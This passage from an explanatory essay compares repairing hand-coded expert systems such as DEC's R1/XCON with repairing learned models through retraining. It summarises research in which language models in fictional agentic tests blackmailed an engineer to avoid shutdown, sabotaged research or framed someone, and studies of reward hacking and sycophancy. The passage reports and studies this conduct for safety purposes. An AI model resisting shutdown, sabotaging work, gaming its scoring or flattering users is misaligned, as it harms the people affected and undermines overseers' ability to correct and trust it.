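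R1, DEC's hand-coded system for configuring computer orders, made 12 mistakes on its 50 test orders. All of them were easy to fix, and people at DEC expected that R1 would soon configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly. From May to December 1980, however, DEC's factories filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Roughly a fifth of these reports were misunderstandings, and another fifth came from data entry errors. If each report concerned one problem, R1's rules or its component database were at fault in about 24 percent of orders.

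Twelve mistakes in 50 orders is also 24 percent, so the raw test result was a much better forecast than the hoped-for 90 percent. The exact match is luck, because by mid-1980 the average order contained many more components than before and McDermott's team had rewritten the program since the test. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

### Predicting which questions a model will get wrong

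Users can't tell from an overall failure rate which answers to distrust. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 percent on a well-known mathematics competition. That score is little help in predicting whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. They tried instead to estimate the chance of success on each question.

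One method for predicting failures uses 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above, to rate what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or picking out relevant information. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and also rated how hard each answer would be to guess. The ratings make some predictions easy to explain. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2.

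To predict whether each of 15 language models would answer correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. The table gives averages weighted toward the more accurate models. AUC measures how well the predictor ranks questions the model got right above those it got wrong. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate.

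| Questions to predict | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks absent from the predictor's training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Whole benchmarks absent from its training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

These are good results for a predictor that uses only 19 numbers as input and takes four seconds to train. The researchers also trained a language model on the full text of the questions, which took 300 hours. It did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and it did drastically worse on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to spurious features of the text, which would mean that a learned predictor of failures can rely on shortcuts too.

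The predictor was also less reliable on questions less like its training data, which is when users most need it. On new benchmarks, AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The most advanced model in the study was OpenAI's o1. Today's leading models are all reasoning models, so the larger drop is probably more relevant to them.

This method can identify questions that are too hard for a model, but it would probably miss failures caused by shortcuts, which often occur on questions that are not hard. It predicts from how demanding a question is, so it makes the same prediction for two versions of a question with the same demands. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in a causal reasoning question made the question no more demanding, but it changed GPT-5.2's answer from right to wrong.

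R1 could handle simple orders long before complex ones, so McDermott could also have predicted that it would fail more often on complex orders. He could not have predicted which missing rules would cause those failures.

### Twenty-fivefold growth in XCON's rules

DEC used R1 through the 1980s under the name XCON, so its record shows what repairing a rule base over several years involves. McDermott gives the number of rules up to 1980. Later counts come from *R1 And Beyond* (1984), by Polit, who worked at DEC; *Expert Systems* (1986), by Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik; and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen.

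| Date of count or publication | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1986 | 3,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

When a factory reported a problem, an engineer first decided whether the cause was a wrong entry in the database, a wrong rule, a missing rule, bad input or a misunderstanding, then passed the problem to the person responsible. The five causes were roughly equally common. Engineers can sort problems this way only because they can trace a configuration back to the rules and data that produced it.

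In the early years, a new rule seldom disturbed the old ones. When two rules matched and one used all the facts that the other used and some more, the engine for R1's language applied the more specific one. A builder could therefore add an exception as a separate rule without changing the general rule. If the pump monitor used the same convention, "if the pressure is below 3 bar and a planned shutdown is in progress, report normal" would override the pressure rule whenever both matched. With almost no change to the existing rules, McDermott's team added about 100 rules for customers with special requirements and another 50 so that R1 could configure an incomplete order without adding parts to it.

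When an expert explained what R1 had done wrong, the conversation usually produced a rule for that problem and several more for situations the expert associated with it. The expert, rather than R1, generalised from the mistake.

By the end of 1979, these additions had left R1 with redundant rules, groups of rules that a single general rule could replace, and easy steps done "the hard way". Rewriting it took about four months of work and removed a third of the rules, although the new version could do slightly more. McDermott warned that building a rule base piece by piece tends to make it convoluted and harder for a maintainer to understand. Such repairs gradually weaken the advantage of rule bases stated in Claim 3.

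Later repairs were less self-contained. Bobrow and colleagues report that fixing a problem could mean redesigning a whole set of rules because a new rule interacted with earlier ones. They also say that maintenance was still expensive, although the program saved enough money to justify it. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's own engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon University, before they could maintain this one.

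By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or some 60 a week. The system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing its successor in a new rule language intended to make maintenance easier.

Only some of those changes were repairs, because DEC kept introducing new products that XCON had to be able to configure. Of some 2,500 rules that Bobrow and colleagues classify, about 35 percent covered new types of computer and 15 percent extended the task, for example to laying out cables. The other half, well over a thousand rules, refined how the program did a task that the original version was already supposed to perform. This work helped XCON configure more than 97 percent of orders for VAX-11 computers by 1986.

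### Training on the test and training on the reasons

A developer can repair a readable learned model much like a rule base, as Caruana did by editing the asthma term. A neural network has no such term to edit, so developers usually repair it by training it further on chosen examples. It is hard to know how far the repair will extend beyond those examples.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In earlier tests, language models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas, and some did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option an average of 22 percent of the time across three tests of this kind, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

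The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests the model could use tools and take actions. The training had missed a case, much as hand-coded rules can. The model still acted, and the researchers think it fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. It misbehaved even more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on a name that should have made no difference.

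They compared several sets of examples as repairs. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Further training | Amount | Harmful choices in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the harmful option not taken | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | About 1% |
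| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples are much less like the tests. They still worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about 1/28 as much data.

The two kinds of training differed more outside the three tests. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result on one such audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included scenarios like the tests, almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models. Those models also differ from it in other ways.

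A repair that works only on the test leaves the fault in place and stops the test from detecting it. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Repairs to a rule base can have the same problem. When McDermott corrected R1's mistakes and reran the orders it had got wrong, their success showed that the corrections worked on those orders, but it was very little evidence of how R1 would handle the next fifty.

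The success of the advice examples depended on the last step in preparing them, not just on their breadth. In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without it, training on the same kind of conversation left the rate of harmful choices at 19 percent, barely better than no repair. The quality of the reasoning in the answers seems to have mattered more than the subject of the conversations. This is loosely similar to the case of R1's experts, whose explanations of a mistake yielded several rules when a correction alone would have yielded one.

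Other kinds of training also carried over to the tests. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, which is still high. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped, even though the model had no use for the tools.

Repairs to a learned system can also wear off with further training, whereas a hand-coded rule stays in place until somebody changes it. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the improvements from documents and stories survived later reinforcement learning. In August 2026 Anthropic published work in which AI agents designed training to reduce ten known failures, but cautioned that it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

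### Side effects of retraining

Adding a rule to a hand-coded system can directly affect only the cases that match the rule's conditions and the rules that use its conclusion. Repairing a neural network with further training changes weights that the network also uses for other cases, so it can alter answers unrelated to the repair.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) measured such effects for consistency training, which rewards a model for agreeing with itself. In one version, the model answers a question several times and then trains on the answer it was most confident about. Developers like the method because it needs few or no human labels, and they often assume it is harmless. Africa and Mani applied seven versions of it to 108 models that they had first trained to have one known fault each.

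Two versions of consistency training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in about 80 percent of runs. But the seven versions reduced sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, in only 12 to 42 percent of runs, and made it worse in most runs. A developer who used consistency training to reduce reward hacking could therefore make the model more sycophantic.

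It made almost no difference to spurious correlations. The models in that part of the study had learned to rate restaurant reviews partly by whether they mentioned "ambiance". The result fits Africa and Mani's general explanation that pressure to be consistent weakens unstable faults and can strengthen stable ones. A classifier that always follows the hospital tag is already consistent, so this pressure would not correct it.

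### Removing one shortcut and exposing another

Real data usually contain several shortcuts, and developers tend to know about only some of them. Alavi analysed the effect of removing only the known shortcuts.

Suppose the pneumonia classifier has a third cue, a mark left by a portable X-ray machine that staff mostly use for very ill patients. The mark indicates the correct diagnosis for 90 percent of patients, and its errors are independent of the other cues' errors. Training gives it a weight of 2.20, while the clinical sign and the tag keep their earlier weights of 1.73 and 2.94. The classifier is right when the cues that point to the correct answer have a larger total weight than the others.

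The developer now learns about the tag, swaps it at random on the training X-rays, and trains the model again. The tag's weight falls to zero. The table shows the result for patients whose clinical sign points to the right diagnosis. A positive total means a correct diagnosis.

| Tag | Machine mark | Total before the repair | Total after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6.87 | 3.93 |
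| Wrong | Right | 0.99 | 3.93 |
| Right | Wrong | 2.47 | −0.47 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −3.41 | −0.47 |

In the third row, the repair turns a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. The weight on the machine mark has not changed, but the clinical sign and the tag together used to outweigh it, and the sign alone does not. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support. It is one explanation for an effect that Li and colleagues reported in 2023 and named Whac-a-Mole, in which reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another.

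The worst row improves from −3.41 to −0.47, but the diagnosis is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this simple model, removing more shortcuts never lowers the accuracy of the worst-off group, even if accuracy falls for other groups. Developers don't always have to remove every shortcut. If the machine mark were right for only 80 percent of patients, its weight would be 1.39, less than the sign's 1.73, and removing the tag alone would make all four rows correct.

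Simulations with finite data matched the predicted direction of change in 99.4 percent of 19,200 comparisons, and neural networks trained on synthetic and real images showed the same general pattern. When Alavi made a partial repair by editing only half of the training examples, however, the targeted shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35 percent of the predicted losses occurred.

The edits themselves can introduce a fault. Developers increasingly use AI models to edit the images and to check the results, and an edit meant to change the tag might also blur the cloudy patch. The classifier then learns from an X-ray labelled "pneumonia" that no longer shows any. If the clinical sign is right with probability p, and the one shortcut left in place is right with probability q, the share of bad edits that the classifier can tolerate before some group goes wrong is

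δ = (p − q) / (2p − 1)

With the sign at 0.85 and the machine mark at 0.80, the tolerance is 0.05 / 0.70, or about 7 percent. If the developer removes the machine mark as well, q becomes 0.5, because no remaining shortcut favours either answer, and the tolerance rises to 50 percent.

Unusually clean training data can make the problem much worse. In one simulation, the real sign and the remaining shortcuts predicted the correct label on every unedited example, and a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced the worst group's accuracy to zero. To fit that one example, the classifier had to ignore the real sign and follow the remaining shortcuts. Alavi therefore recommends having people check a random sample of the edits and stopping training before the classifier fits every example.
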